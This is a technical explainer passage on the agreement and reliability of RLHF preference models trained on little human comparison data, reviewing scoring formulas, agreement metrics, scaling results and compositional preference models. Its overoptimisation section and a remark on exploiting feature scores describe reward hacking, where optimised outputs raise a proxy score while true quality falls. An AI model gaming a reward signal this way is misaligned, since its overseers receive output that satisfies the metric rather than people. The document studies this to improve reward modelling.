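# How consistent preference models are when trained on little human comparison data

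## Preference models and how their agreement is measured

A preference model is a machine-learning model that scores text, usually answers from an AI system, giving higher scores to the answers people prefer. Developers build such models because people can recognise a helpful answer or a good summary far more easily than they can write a rule for one. The model learns from people's comparisons of answers, and developers then optimise the AI system against the preference model's scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the preference model serves as the reward model.

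Human comparisons are expensive to collect. The training data for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early use of the method on language models, took thousands of hours of labelling, and many projects can afford far less. Two preference models trained by the same recipe on different small samples of comparisons may score the same answer differently. Systems optimised against the two models would then behave differently, even though nobody intended them to.

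To reduce disagreement between preference models, some researchers collect more comparisons or start from a stronger language model. Others restrict the preference model to a few human-readable features, or have a language model learn written criteria from the comparisons. Still others accept the disagreement, measure it and treat it as a warning. Comparing these approaches requires some knowledge of what a preference model computes and what it means for two preference models to agree.

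### From comparisons to scores

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and one person's judgment of which response is better. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a language model built by the AI company Anthropic. At every turn, they saw two candidate replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. The first batch contained 44,000 of these helpfulness comparisons.

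The number of comparisons can overstate how much information a preference model is trained on. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons, but far fewer than 36 independent pieces of information. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the preference model overfit in a single pass, so they had to process each prompt's comparisons as one unit.

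The usual bridge from scores to predictions is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y1 to y2 is then

p(y1 preferred) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that either is preferred is 50%. A response that leads by 1 has a 73% probability of being preferred, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% probability. Training adjusts the model to make the observed verdicts as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is 0.31 when the preferred response leads by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1.

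A standard preference model is a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* started with a model already fine-tuned to write summaries, added a linear layer with random initial weights to produce this number, and trained the result on comparisons with the loss above. This training can change every weight in the network. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, so 10,000 comparisons supply at most 10,000 bits to a network that may have billions of weights. What the comparisons don't determine depends on the model's pretraining and on randomness in the training run.

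### Why raw scores do not compare

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the scores of all responses to a prompt therefore changes neither the predictions nor the loss. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. Training does not fix the level of the scores, so two runs can end at different levels.

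Here is an invented example, with five responses to one prompt and two preference models, A and B.

| Response | Model A | Model B, raw | Model B, minus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| S | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| T | −2 | 3 | −2 |

The two models' raw scores differ on every item. Subtracting 5 from each of B's scores changes none of B's predictions and gives both models an average score of zero. After this shift, the models give S and T identical scores and differ only on P, Q and R.

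Researchers pick the zero point in various ways. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shift each model's scores so that responses from the system before optimisation average zero. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, shift and rescale each model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the training data. Both methods subtract the same number from a model's scores on every prompt, so they don't remove constants that differ from prompt to prompt. These constants do little harm when comparing responses to the same prompt or averaging over many prompts, but they matter when taking the minimum or median of several models' scores on a single response. Eisenstein and colleagues needed to do this, so they added a small penalty to the training loss on the squared sum of the two scores in each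 pair, which pulls each pair's average towards zero. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, avoid the problem by comparing only differences between scores.

Unlike shifting the scores, rescaling them changes the model's predictions. The size of the difference between two scores represents the model's confidence, so doubling all the scores turns a 73% prediction into an 88% one. Bai and colleagues found these predictions very well calibrated in models trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, meaning that people preferred the higher-scored response about as often as the formula predicted. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation discards the information about confidence but does not change any ranking or choice.

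### Four measures of agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of response pairs that two models order the same way. Five responses make ten pairs. Models A and B order eight of them the same way and disagree on two (P against Q, and P against R), so their agreement is 80%. The share on which they disagree, here 20%, is called "churn" in the literature on classifiers. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) defines churn as the proportion of examples on which two models' predictions differ.

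Rank correlation compares whole orderings. Model A ranks P to T as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and model B ranks them 3, 1, 2, 4, 5. Spearman's version adds up the squared differences in rank (4 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 6), then computes 1 − 6 × 6 / (5 × 24) = 0.7. Identical orderings give 1, exactly reversed orderings give −1, and unrelated orderings give about 0.

Both of these measures count a disagreement over the two worst responses as heavily as one over the two best, but in practice the top of the list matters far more. The simplest way to use a preference model is best-of-n, which means drawing n responses from the system and keeping the one with the highest score. Another measure of agreement is therefore whether two models keep the same response. When choosing from all five responses, model A keeps P and model B keeps Q, so they disagree on this measure.

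The last measure is the gap between two models' scores on responses that one of them selected. Model A gives its own choice, P, a score of 2 and model B gives P a score of 0, so the gap is 2. Go and colleagues applied this measure to pairs of models fitted on separate halves of a dataset. Unlike the other three, it requires normalised scores. It is also not symmetric, since the gap on model B's choice, Q, is only 1.

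The table below takes every possible set of n responses out of the five and averages.

| n | Same best-of-n choice | Average gap on model A's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0% | 2.0 |

At n = 2 the same-choice measure is the share of pairs on which the models agree. At larger n it falls sharply while the gap grows, because selection by model A favours responses that model A rates higher than model B does. The invented scores exaggerate this effect by putting all the disagreement at the top, but one should expect the same direction whenever two models make different errors. Two models can therefore agree on a reassuring share of pairs and still behave differently when used for selection. The same-choice measure can also overstate the problem, since it hardly matters whether a model keeps P or Q if they are about equally good.

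Larger n means stronger optimisation, and researchers usually put a number on its strength with the KL divergence between the optimised system's outputs and the original ones. For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. It gives 1.84 at n = 16 and 4.55 at n = 256. The derivation is short. Replace each response's score by its percentile u among everything the system might produce, so that u is uniform between 0 and 1. Keeping the best of n changes the density of u from 1 to n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under the new density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and that average is −1/n.

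The formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. They also show that it can be far too high. If a system has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69), however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the likeliest response is far below 1, which should normally be true for all but very short answers. Gao and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n to reach a comparable result, so the same KL figure does not represent the same amount of optimisation in the two methods.

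### Agreement is not accuracy

A preference model's accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response the person preferred. If two models are each 70% accurate, how often do they agree?

A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so two models that are both wrong about a pair agree with each other. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose each model is wrong on 30% of pairs, and let w be the share of pairs on which both are wrong. Then each model is the only one wrong on 0.3 − w of the pairs, and the share on which they agree is 1 − 2(0.3 − w) = 0.4 + 2w. If their errors never overlap, w is 0 and they agree on 40% of pairs. If their errors overlap completely, w is 0.3 and they agree on 100%. If their errors are independent, w is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and they agree on 58%.

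So models with the same accuracy can vary widely in how often they agree. The range is narrower at higher accuracy. Watson-Daniels and colleagues calculate that classifiers with 90% and 91% accuracy can differ on anything from 1% to 19% of cases. The formula is more useful for calculating shared errors from measured agreement. If two 70% models agree on 85% of pairs, then w is 0.225, and each model shares three quarters of its errors with the other.

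In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) prove the general lower limit on agreement for any number of yes-or-no classifiers. For two models with 30% error, it gives the same 40%. For five such models, average pairwise agreement must be at least 50%, and for 25 models at least 56%. The minimum approaches 58% as the number grows, because three or more models can't all give different answers to a yes-or-no question. Real models can agree far more often than this minimum. Singh and Castillo built 78 similarly accurate models to predict reoffending after release from prisons in Catalonia. Two models drawn at random gave the same prediction in 91% of cases, and the disagreements clustered near the decision threshold. This is encouraging, but these were small linear scoring models with built-in constraints on the direction of each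 feature's effect. Singh and Castillo suspect that the constraints helped, and a fine-tuned language model has no such constraints.

Underspecification occurs when the training data leave several equally accurate models possible that behave differently on new inputs. Accuracy on held-out comparisons does not reveal it. Eisenstein and colleagues brought the term to reward modelling with a study of 25 models per task that differed only in their random seeds. The risk arises because people use these models to optimise a system, which is meant to move the system's outputs away from the responses that the comparisons covered.

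### What varies between runs

An agreement figure means little unless we know what differed between the two training runs. One obvious possibility is the sample of comparisons. Bai and colleagues split their data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half, so that they could optimise a system against one model and check it with the other.

Two random seeds also matter. The fine-tuning seed determines, for example, the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, the pretraining seed determined the language model's initial parameters and the sample of text used to pretrain it. Because pretraining is expensive, most studies start every run from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues object that the two models in Bai and colleagues' split-half test shared the same pretraining data,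 so they might also share errors that the test cannot reveal.

The labels are also noisy, because people often disagree about which of two responses is better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced no training data did so 77.3% of the time. Both projects trained and instructed their labelers closely. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers follow their own intuitions, and found that they agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement rates as low as about 65% and attribute them to missing context. For example, which of two explanations is better may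 depend on whether the reader is a doctor, and the prompt doesn't include that information.

The choice of pairs also affects these figures. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept only the two best candidate reports for each query, reasoning that a model learns little from easy pairs. They then needed a majority vote among at least three experts to settle each label.

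People also don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. When they had originally called one response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%). The sample is tiny, but a rate so close to the 50% expected by chance fits the argument in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some labels record a stable preference, some a weak one that depends on the context, and some no preference at all.

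The arithmetic from the previous section also gives a rough error rate for human labels. Assume that every pair has one right answer and that each person finds it independently with probability q. Two people then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this to 73% gives q = 0.84, or about one wrong label in six. A flawless preference model would score only 84% on such labels. The assumption is crude, since errors surely cluster on close calls and some pairs have no right answer, but the estimate shows why an accuracy near 70% need not be a bad result. This error rate is a problem for small datasets, because about 160 of 1,000 comparisons would be wrong, and a second sample of 1,000 would contain a different 160 errors.

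### Gold models and overoptimisation

Human labels are noisy and expensive, which makes it hard to tell whether an optimised system has improved. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the human labellers with a gold model, a preference model whose scores are treated as the truth in the experiment. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They used most of these synthetic comparisons to train "proxy" models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise against a proxy and look up the true score of every output at almost no cost. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses this design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and adds noise to the gold model's labels in some runs.

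Such experiments typically show overoptimisation. As optimisation against the proxy gets stronger, the gold score rises, levels off, and eventually falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. The effect also occurs with human labels. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, people judged summaries from systems optimised to different degrees. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, and the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

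A gold model is still easier for a proxy to imitate than human judgement is. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3-style networks with a scalar output, so a proxy could in principle have matched the gold model closely, and the labels contained no noise. Human preferences offer neither advantage, so this set-up probably overestimates how much optimisation a proxy could withstand if it were trained on human comparisons.

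## The case for more comparisons and a stronger base model

Two preference models trained on different sets of 1,000 comparisons may disagree because 1,000 is too few. One small sample may happen to contain many prompts about cooking, and another many careless labels. As samples grow, these differences average out and the models should converge. On this view, developers should collect more comparisons, start from a better pretrained language model (the base model), or generate extra comparisons artificially, rather than restrict the preference model to a few features. A restricted model would keep some of its errors however much data it received, while a flexible one could keep improving.

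Basic statistics supports this argument. The typical error of an estimate usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times the data halves the error. In an invented example, one response truly deserves a score 1 point above another, and a preference model trained on 1,000 comparisons estimates this gap with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. The model then ranks the better response first 84% of the time, so two independent runs order the pair the same way 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). The table repeats the calculation for larger samples and for a pair separated by only 0.1.

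| Comparisons | Typical error in the gap | Agreement when the true gap is 1 | Agreement when the true gap is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | 96% | 51% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 100% | 73% |

More data quickly removes disagreement over clear cases. Disagreement over close calls lasts much longer, but there a wrong choice costs little.

The calculation assumes that the errors of different runs scatter around the right answer, and that the comparisons determine that answer. The first assumption can fail if most labelers favour long answers regardless of quality, because every run will learn to favour them and more data from the same labelers won't help. The second can fail because of underspecification, since even models trained on the same comparisons can disagree if their seeds differ.

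### Accuracy against dataset size

Bai and colleagues trained preference models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each model saw each comparison only once, so its accuracy partway through training gives a rough idea of how a model trained on a smaller dataset would do. For the helpfulness comparisons, they summarised the results in a formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / (8 × 10⁴)),

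where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons.

The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm in the formula, but elsewhere it equates log 10 / 400 with 1/174, which is correct only for natural logarithms. If the formula also uses natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in data adds 0.015 × 2.30 = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the data adds 1 point. A tenfold increase in parameters adds 1.6 points, about as much as tripling the data. With base-10 logarithms, a tenfold increase in data would add only 1.5 points.

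For the 52-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts the following.

| Comparisons | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 65.0% |
| 10,000 | 68.4% |
| 100,000 | 71.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 75.3% |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the dataset contained about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons. The first row is probably too optimistic for a project with only 1,000 comparisons in total and an ordinary base model, because Bai and colleagues had already trained these models on comparisons constructed from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before using any crowdworker data.

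The formula doesn't hold for every dataset. When Bai and colleagues trained the same series of models on the summary comparisons from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the models' behaviour changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They could not fit a simple trend to the results, and they suspect the change is related to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries.

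These gains in accuracy could come with small or large gains in agreement. If two models' errors were independent, they would agree on 54% of pairs at an accuracy of 65.0% and on 60% at 71.9%. A hundred times more data would then raise agreement by about 5 points. But the errors of two models trained the same way should overlap more as their samples grow, because the models are converging on the same function. In the limit they would make exactly the same mistakes, including apparent mistakes on pairs that a person labelled wrongly. Agreement could then approach 100% while accuracy stayed close to 72%. Either outcome is consistent with the same accuracy curve, so the rate at which accuracy rises is weak evidence for or against collecting more data.

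Bai and colleagues came closer to measuring agreement when they trained two preference models on separate halves of about 140,000 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. As they optimised a system against one of the models, the two models' average scores stayed close for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for optimisation gave clearly higher scores than the other. So about 70,000 comparisons per model, far more than most small projects have, were not enough to keep the scores close under heavy optimisation. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones, which supports starting from a stronger base model. Because the test used halves of a single dataset, it doesn't show how the gap changes with the number of comparisons.

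Average accuracy also doesn't show how well a model compares good responses. Bai and colleagues found that their models were less accurate on pairs in which both responses had high scores. Such pairs are harder to judge, their scores are closer together, and the training data contained few of them. Collecting comparisons of better responses addresses the last problem. Over about five weeks, they repeatedly retrained the system and gathered another 22,000 comparisons from the improved versions. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting systems, and a controlled experiment with the dataset size held fixed also supported collecting data this way. A developer who can collect only a few thousand more comparisons should therefore choose carefully which responses to compare.

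Further evidence also supports using a larger base model. Gao and colleagues held the training data at 90,000 comparisons and varied only the size of the preference model. The coefficients that describe how the gold score rises and falls under optimisation changed smoothly enough with model size for the researchers to predict the highest gold score at each size. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, people clearly preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter system to those of a 1.3-billion-parameter one, but the reward model grew along with the system, so the comparison can't separate their contributions. Neither result concerns small datasets. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* goes down to 600 gold-labelled comparisons and fits the reward gained through optimisation with a square-root-logarithm law.

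### Pretraining on forum votes

Votes on internet forums are a cheap substitute for paid comparisons. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They counted the answer with more net upvotes in each pair as the preferred one, and used each pair once.

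The choice of forum mattered a great deal. In a preliminary test with 800,000 pairs from each source, a model trained on StackExchange scored 84.4% on RewardBench, a common test for preference models, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3%. Much of what a preference model needs to learn apparently has little to do with the subject of the conversation, which is encouraging for training on data from other sources.

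Wang and colleagues then tracked the test loss as training went on. They looked for a power law, in which each doubling of the data reduces the loss by the same proportion. Whether they found one depended on the kind of test:

- On adversarial tests, where the worse response is well written but contains an error or misses the question, the loss followed a power law at every model size.
- On objective tests, where one answer is verifiably correct, the largest model improved steadily. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on two tests and got worse on harder ones, and the smallest model did not learn to generalise to any of them.
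- On subjective tests, which record the opinions of people or of GPT-4, the loss soon stopped falling or even rose. No model size escaped this.

Bai and colleagues found that their preference models could be confidently wrong about polished answers with subtle inaccuracies. The first result suggests that enough data reduces such errors. The last result is much less encouraging, because most projects collect human comparisons to learn subjective preferences.

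Wang and colleagues attribute part of the failure to style. Early in training, the model relied heavily on length. It was right on 82% of the validation pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. With more data, it slowly improved on the second group and became less dependent on style. Some subjective tests reward long, heavily formatted answers, so a model that loses this bias also loses points. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model mostly beat the 7-billion-parameter one on these tests. But even the corrected scores did not improve steadily with more data, and the researchers leave the reason open. The early-training result also suggests that models trained on little data may agree for a bad reason, since two runs that both rely on length will often make the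 same choice.

For a project with few comparisons, the forum model is useful mainly as a starting point. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on three smaller preference datasets, with and without the forum training. The table gives accuracy in per cent after the correction for style. The averages for the eight objective and three adversarial tests are calculated from the individual test results.

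| Fine-tuning data | Objective tests, without → with forum training | Adversarial tests | Human choices in Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 69.7 → 74.9 | 83.0 → 86.4 | 64.8 → 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 72.2 → 75.5 | 84.0 → 83.5 | 65.1 → 66.9 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 78.1 → 79.0 | 85.9 → 85.5 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

On the objective tests, forum training was worth about 5 points with 7,000 pairs, 3 points with 100,000 and 1 point with 800,000. Forum training plus 7,000 pairs even beat 100,000 pairs without it. This is the best evidence for the whole approach, although the three datasets differ in quality and content as well as size, so nobody should read the table as an exchange rate between the two kinds of data. The gains in predicting people's choices in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, were smaller, at about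 2 points for the two smaller datasets and 1 point for the largest. (The paper states its gains relative to the original score. Its largest, 14%, is a rise from 60.8% to 69.3% on a coding test.)

These scores are reported without any spread across repeated runs, and they measure accuracy, so they don't show whether two forum-trained models agree with each other more than two ordinary ones do. They probably do, because both start from the same weights and need to change less during training, but they also inherit the same mistakes from those weights. The training curves are another reason to repeat the runs. At about 12.6 million pairs, the loss of the 72-billion-parameter model suddenly dropped, which Wang and colleagues interpret as the discovery of a better representation of preferences. Repeating the run could show whether this drop happens reliably or depends on the random seed.

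Wang and colleagues themselves don't think scale will solve the subjective part of the problem. They point out that rules and reference answers can now supply much of the reward for mathematics, coding and factual accuracy, but that preference models are still essential where no such check exists. They think progress there depends less on more pretraining data than on better ways of collecting and modelling people's judgements.

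### Getting more out of a few thousand comparisons

Another option is to multiply the comparisons that a project already has. Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, do this with a generative preference model, a language model that writes out its reasoning about two responses and then names the better one. Their method has four steps:

1. They fine-tune the base model on examples of step-by-step reasoning.
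2. For each human comparison, they have the model write several judgements under different prompts and random seeds, without telling it which response the person preferred.
3. They sort the judgements into correct and incorrect ones according to the human label, and split each group by how confident the model was, as measured by the probability that it assigned to its own words.
4. They pair every correct judgement with every incorrect one and train the model to prefer the correct one.

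One human comparison with two correct and three incorrect judgements gives six training pairs. Training uses a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that raises the probability of preferred texts relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. Pairs of confident judgements get more weight. If the paper's scaling constant is 1, for instance, a confidently correct judgement paired with a confidently incorrect one gets a weight of 4.0, while a pair of hesitant judgements gets 2.1.

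With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 3,000 comparisons, this method reached 80.4% on RewardBench. Zhao and colleagues also trained it on 3,000 medical comparisons, and it reached 83.0% on a set of medical questions. A standard preference model trained on the same number of comparisons scored 61.2% and 68.0%. This contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the standard model scored below chance on two other tests (46.7% and 44.2%), so something had probably gone wrong with its training or with the match between training and test data. A fairer baseline is the same Llama model prompted to judge without any preference training. It scored 65.0% on RewardBench and between 63% and 66% on the two tests where the standard model fell below chance. The new method still beat it on all four tests, by 6 to 32 points.

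The paper's ablation results are also odd. Accuracy fell from 83.9% to 66.2% without the confidence weighting, and to 67.9% without the sampled judgements. Each half of the method alone did slightly worse than the standard model's 68.5% in that experiment, while both together did 15 points better. The two halves may really interact, but a single run of each version can't establish that. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs and no measure of agreement.

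The method also can't correct the human labels. It sorts every judgement by the label on the original comparison, so if that label is wrong, all the good judgements of that pair are treated as bad. Two projects with different samples of 3,000 comparisons would multiply different errors. The extra pairs may make training more stable, but the data still contains only 3,000 human judgements, not 18,000.

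Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, generate synthetic embeddings rather than text. They pass each prompt and response through an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and keep the embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text inside the model. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each embedding to 16 numbers and then reconstruct it, with an extra term in its loss that pushes preferred and rejected responses apart. They then add a little random noise to the 16 numbers and decode the result, which gives the embedding of a synthetic response similar to the original. Finally, they pair real and synthetic preferred responses with real and synthetic rejected ones, and train a small scoring network on these pairs.

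They prove that the gap in true score between an imaginary preferred response and an imaginary rejected one is at least the original gap minus an allowance for noise and reconstruction errors. The procedure therefore preserves clear preferences. If the original gap is smaller than the allowance, the new pair may have the wrong label.

Tao and colleagues started with 1,000 comparisons and judged each preference model by best-of-16 selection, using a separate gold model to score the chosen responses. On the dataset of Bai and colleagues, the average gold score rose from 1.43 without synthetic pairs to 1.86 with twice the data and 2.20 with eight times as much. Generating new responses as text and fine-tuning the whole model reached only 1.93 at eight times the data, even though a reward model trained on more than 100,000 comparisons had labelled those responses. When the researchers replaced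 the autoencoder that generated the synthetic pairs with draws from a simple normal distribution, the score at eight times the data was 0.94, lower than with no synthetic pairs. In a separate experiment with 100 original comparisons, fourfold synthesis raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93.

Unlike the other studies of extra data, this one reports a spread over three runs for its own method. On the dataset of Bai and colleagues, the spread grew from 0.04 with twice the data to 0.12 with eight times the data. Three runs are too few to support a firm conclusion, but one would expect the spread to shrink if synthetic pairs worked like additional human comparisons. The spread also does not measure agreement, because two preference models can choose different responses to every prompt and still achieve the same average gold score.

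This result is also harder to cite in favour of flexible models because, for this result, Tao and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained only the scoring network on top of it, which has about a million weights. In a separate test, before adding any synthetic data, they fine-tuned all 8 billion weights on the same 1,000 comparisons. Full fine-tuning scored 1.49 against 1.43 for the small network on the dataset of Bai and colleagues, and 0.69 against 0.78 on Reddit summaries. With so few comparisons, adjusting every weight gained very little on the first task and seems to have done some harm on the second.

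## The case for a few named features

Go and colleagues proposed the compositional preference model (CPM) in 2023. An unmodified language model, called the extractor, first scores each response on a fixed list of features such as factuality and readability. The human comparisons determine only how much each feature counts. A CPM therefore has only 14 weights to fit, compared with about a million in Tao and colleagues' small scoring network.

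The argument for this design starts from the fact that two responses differ in hundreds of ways, and a comparison label doesn't show which difference mattered to the person who chose. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, and nobody would guess that the student prefers names early in the alphabet. Standard training gives a preference model no such common sense, so every difference that its internal representation encodes is an equally plausible reason for the choice.

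Irrelevant features are more likely to look predictive when the sample is small. If a list contains 4,096 yes-or-no features unrelated to quality, each has a 2.8% chance of favouring the preferred response at least 60 times in 100 comparisons, so more than 100 of them will look like useful predictors. A second sample of 100 comparisons will produce a different set, and a model trained on it will learn different chance patterns. With only 14 irrelevant features, the expected number that look useful is 0.4. With 1,000 comparisons and the same 60% threshold, the expected number is practically zero for either list, so a short list helps most when data is scarce.

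### How a compositional preference model scores a response

Go and colleagues build the model in five steps:

1. They choose 13 features: helpfulness, specificity, grasp of the user's intent, factuality, ease of understanding, relevance, readability, sufficient detail, bias, repetitiveness, excessive length, failure to consider the user's individual preferences and failure to consider the context. The measured length of the response is the fourteenth.
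2. They prompt the extractor separately for each of the 13 features, asking for a number from 1 to 10. The low end is always the bad one, so for bias a 1 means "very biased" and a 10 means "not biased at all". They always take the extractor's likeliest answer, which removes randomness from the scores.
3. They shift and rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the training data.
4. For each comparison, they subtract the feature scores of one response from those of the other.
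5. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the human choice from these differences.

The fitted formula is

p(y1 preferred) = sigmoid(λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + … + λ₁₄d₁₄),

where d₁ is the difference between the two responses on the first feature and λ₁ is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the weighted sum of a response's features as its score. A penalty on large weights discourages the regression from fitting noise. To choose the type and strength of the penalty, Go and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation: they fit the weights on four fifths of the training data, test them on the remaining fifth, and rotate until each fifth has served as the test.

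They tried two extractors, GPT-3.5 from OpenAI and Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters. For GPT-3.5, they published all 14 weights and the values of five features for some example responses. In one example, a user asked what a person can create with Java programming. The first response described Java in one sentence as a language for writing computer applications, and the second was the single word "Robots".

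| Feature | Sentence about Java | "Robots" | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.700 | 0.246 | 0.172 |
| Readability | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0 | 0.184 | 0 |
| Sufficient detail | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.988 | 0.235 | 0.232 |
| Factuality | 1.690 | −0.569 | 2.259 | 0.187 | 0.422 |
| Considers the context | 2.117 | −0.239 | 2.356 | 0.043 | 0.101 |

The contributions add up to 0.93, and sigmoid(0.93) is 0.72, so on these five features alone, the model gives the sentence about Java a 72% chance of being preferred. These five account for 63% of the total weight. The other nine features would change the figure, probably upwards, since the sentence is also longer and more specific.

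Nearly half of the lead comes from factuality, which is odd because "Robots" is not a false answer. The published factuality values range from −0.851 to 1.690 in nine steps of 0.282, so the two ends must be raw scores of 1 and 10. On that scale, "Robots" got 2 and the sentence about Java got 10. Another response attributed the *Mona Lisa* to a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" of the late 18th century and got 5, slightly above the training average. A feature's name is therefore only a rough guide to what the extractor measures.

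The weights warrant similar caution because they depend on which model extracts the features. With GPT-3.5 as the extractor, readability has a weight of 0.184 and consideration of the context 0.043. With Flan-T5, the weights are −0.120 and 0.420. Go and colleagues describe the order of the weights as generally consistent between the extractors, except for a few features, but the rank correlation between the two lists is only 0.27. One reason may be that most of the features are positively correlated. When two features measure nearly the same thing, weight can shift from one to the other with little effect on the regression's predictions. Two CPMs can therefore give similar scores with quite different weights.

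Even so, a developer can inspect far more of a CPM than of a standard preference model. Go and colleagues tracked the features of the selected responses as n grew in best-of-n selection. Detail and consideration of the context rose more than readability did, so they could see what the optimisation favoured. In a blog post about the method, they add that the extractor scores each feature in a separate context that doesn't mention the other features or how the score will be used, which should leave less room for strategic scoring. Their claim that a model with only 13 parameters is very hard to exploit seems too strong, because the count leaves out the extractor's billions of parameters, and a response that merely sounds factual can still gain points for factuality.

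### Why 14 weights need few comparisons

Standard statistics gives a rough estimate of how quickly such a model should settle. The estimate assumes that the features are uncorrelated, that the two responses in each comparison are unrelated, and that most comparisons are close calls. The typical random error in each weight is then about √(2/N) for N comparisons. This is 0.14 for 100 comparisons, more than half the largest weight in the GPT-3.5 model, and 0.014 for 10,000.

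Across 14 standardised features, these errors add a variance of 14 × 2/N = 28/N to the score. The published GPT-3.5 weights give the score itself a variance of 0.226, which is the sum of their squares. If two models come from separate samples, their errors are independent, and the correlation between their scores is

0.226 / (0.226 + 28/N).

The table also shows two of the measures of agreement described earlier, calculated from this correlation by assuming that scores are normally distributed. The gap, in standard deviations, is 2.83 × (1 − correlation). The factor 2.83 is the average highest value among 256 draws from a standard normal distribution.

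| Comparisons per model | Correlation of scores | Pairs ordered the same way | Score gap on the best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 65% | 1.6 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 80% | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 85% | 0.3 |
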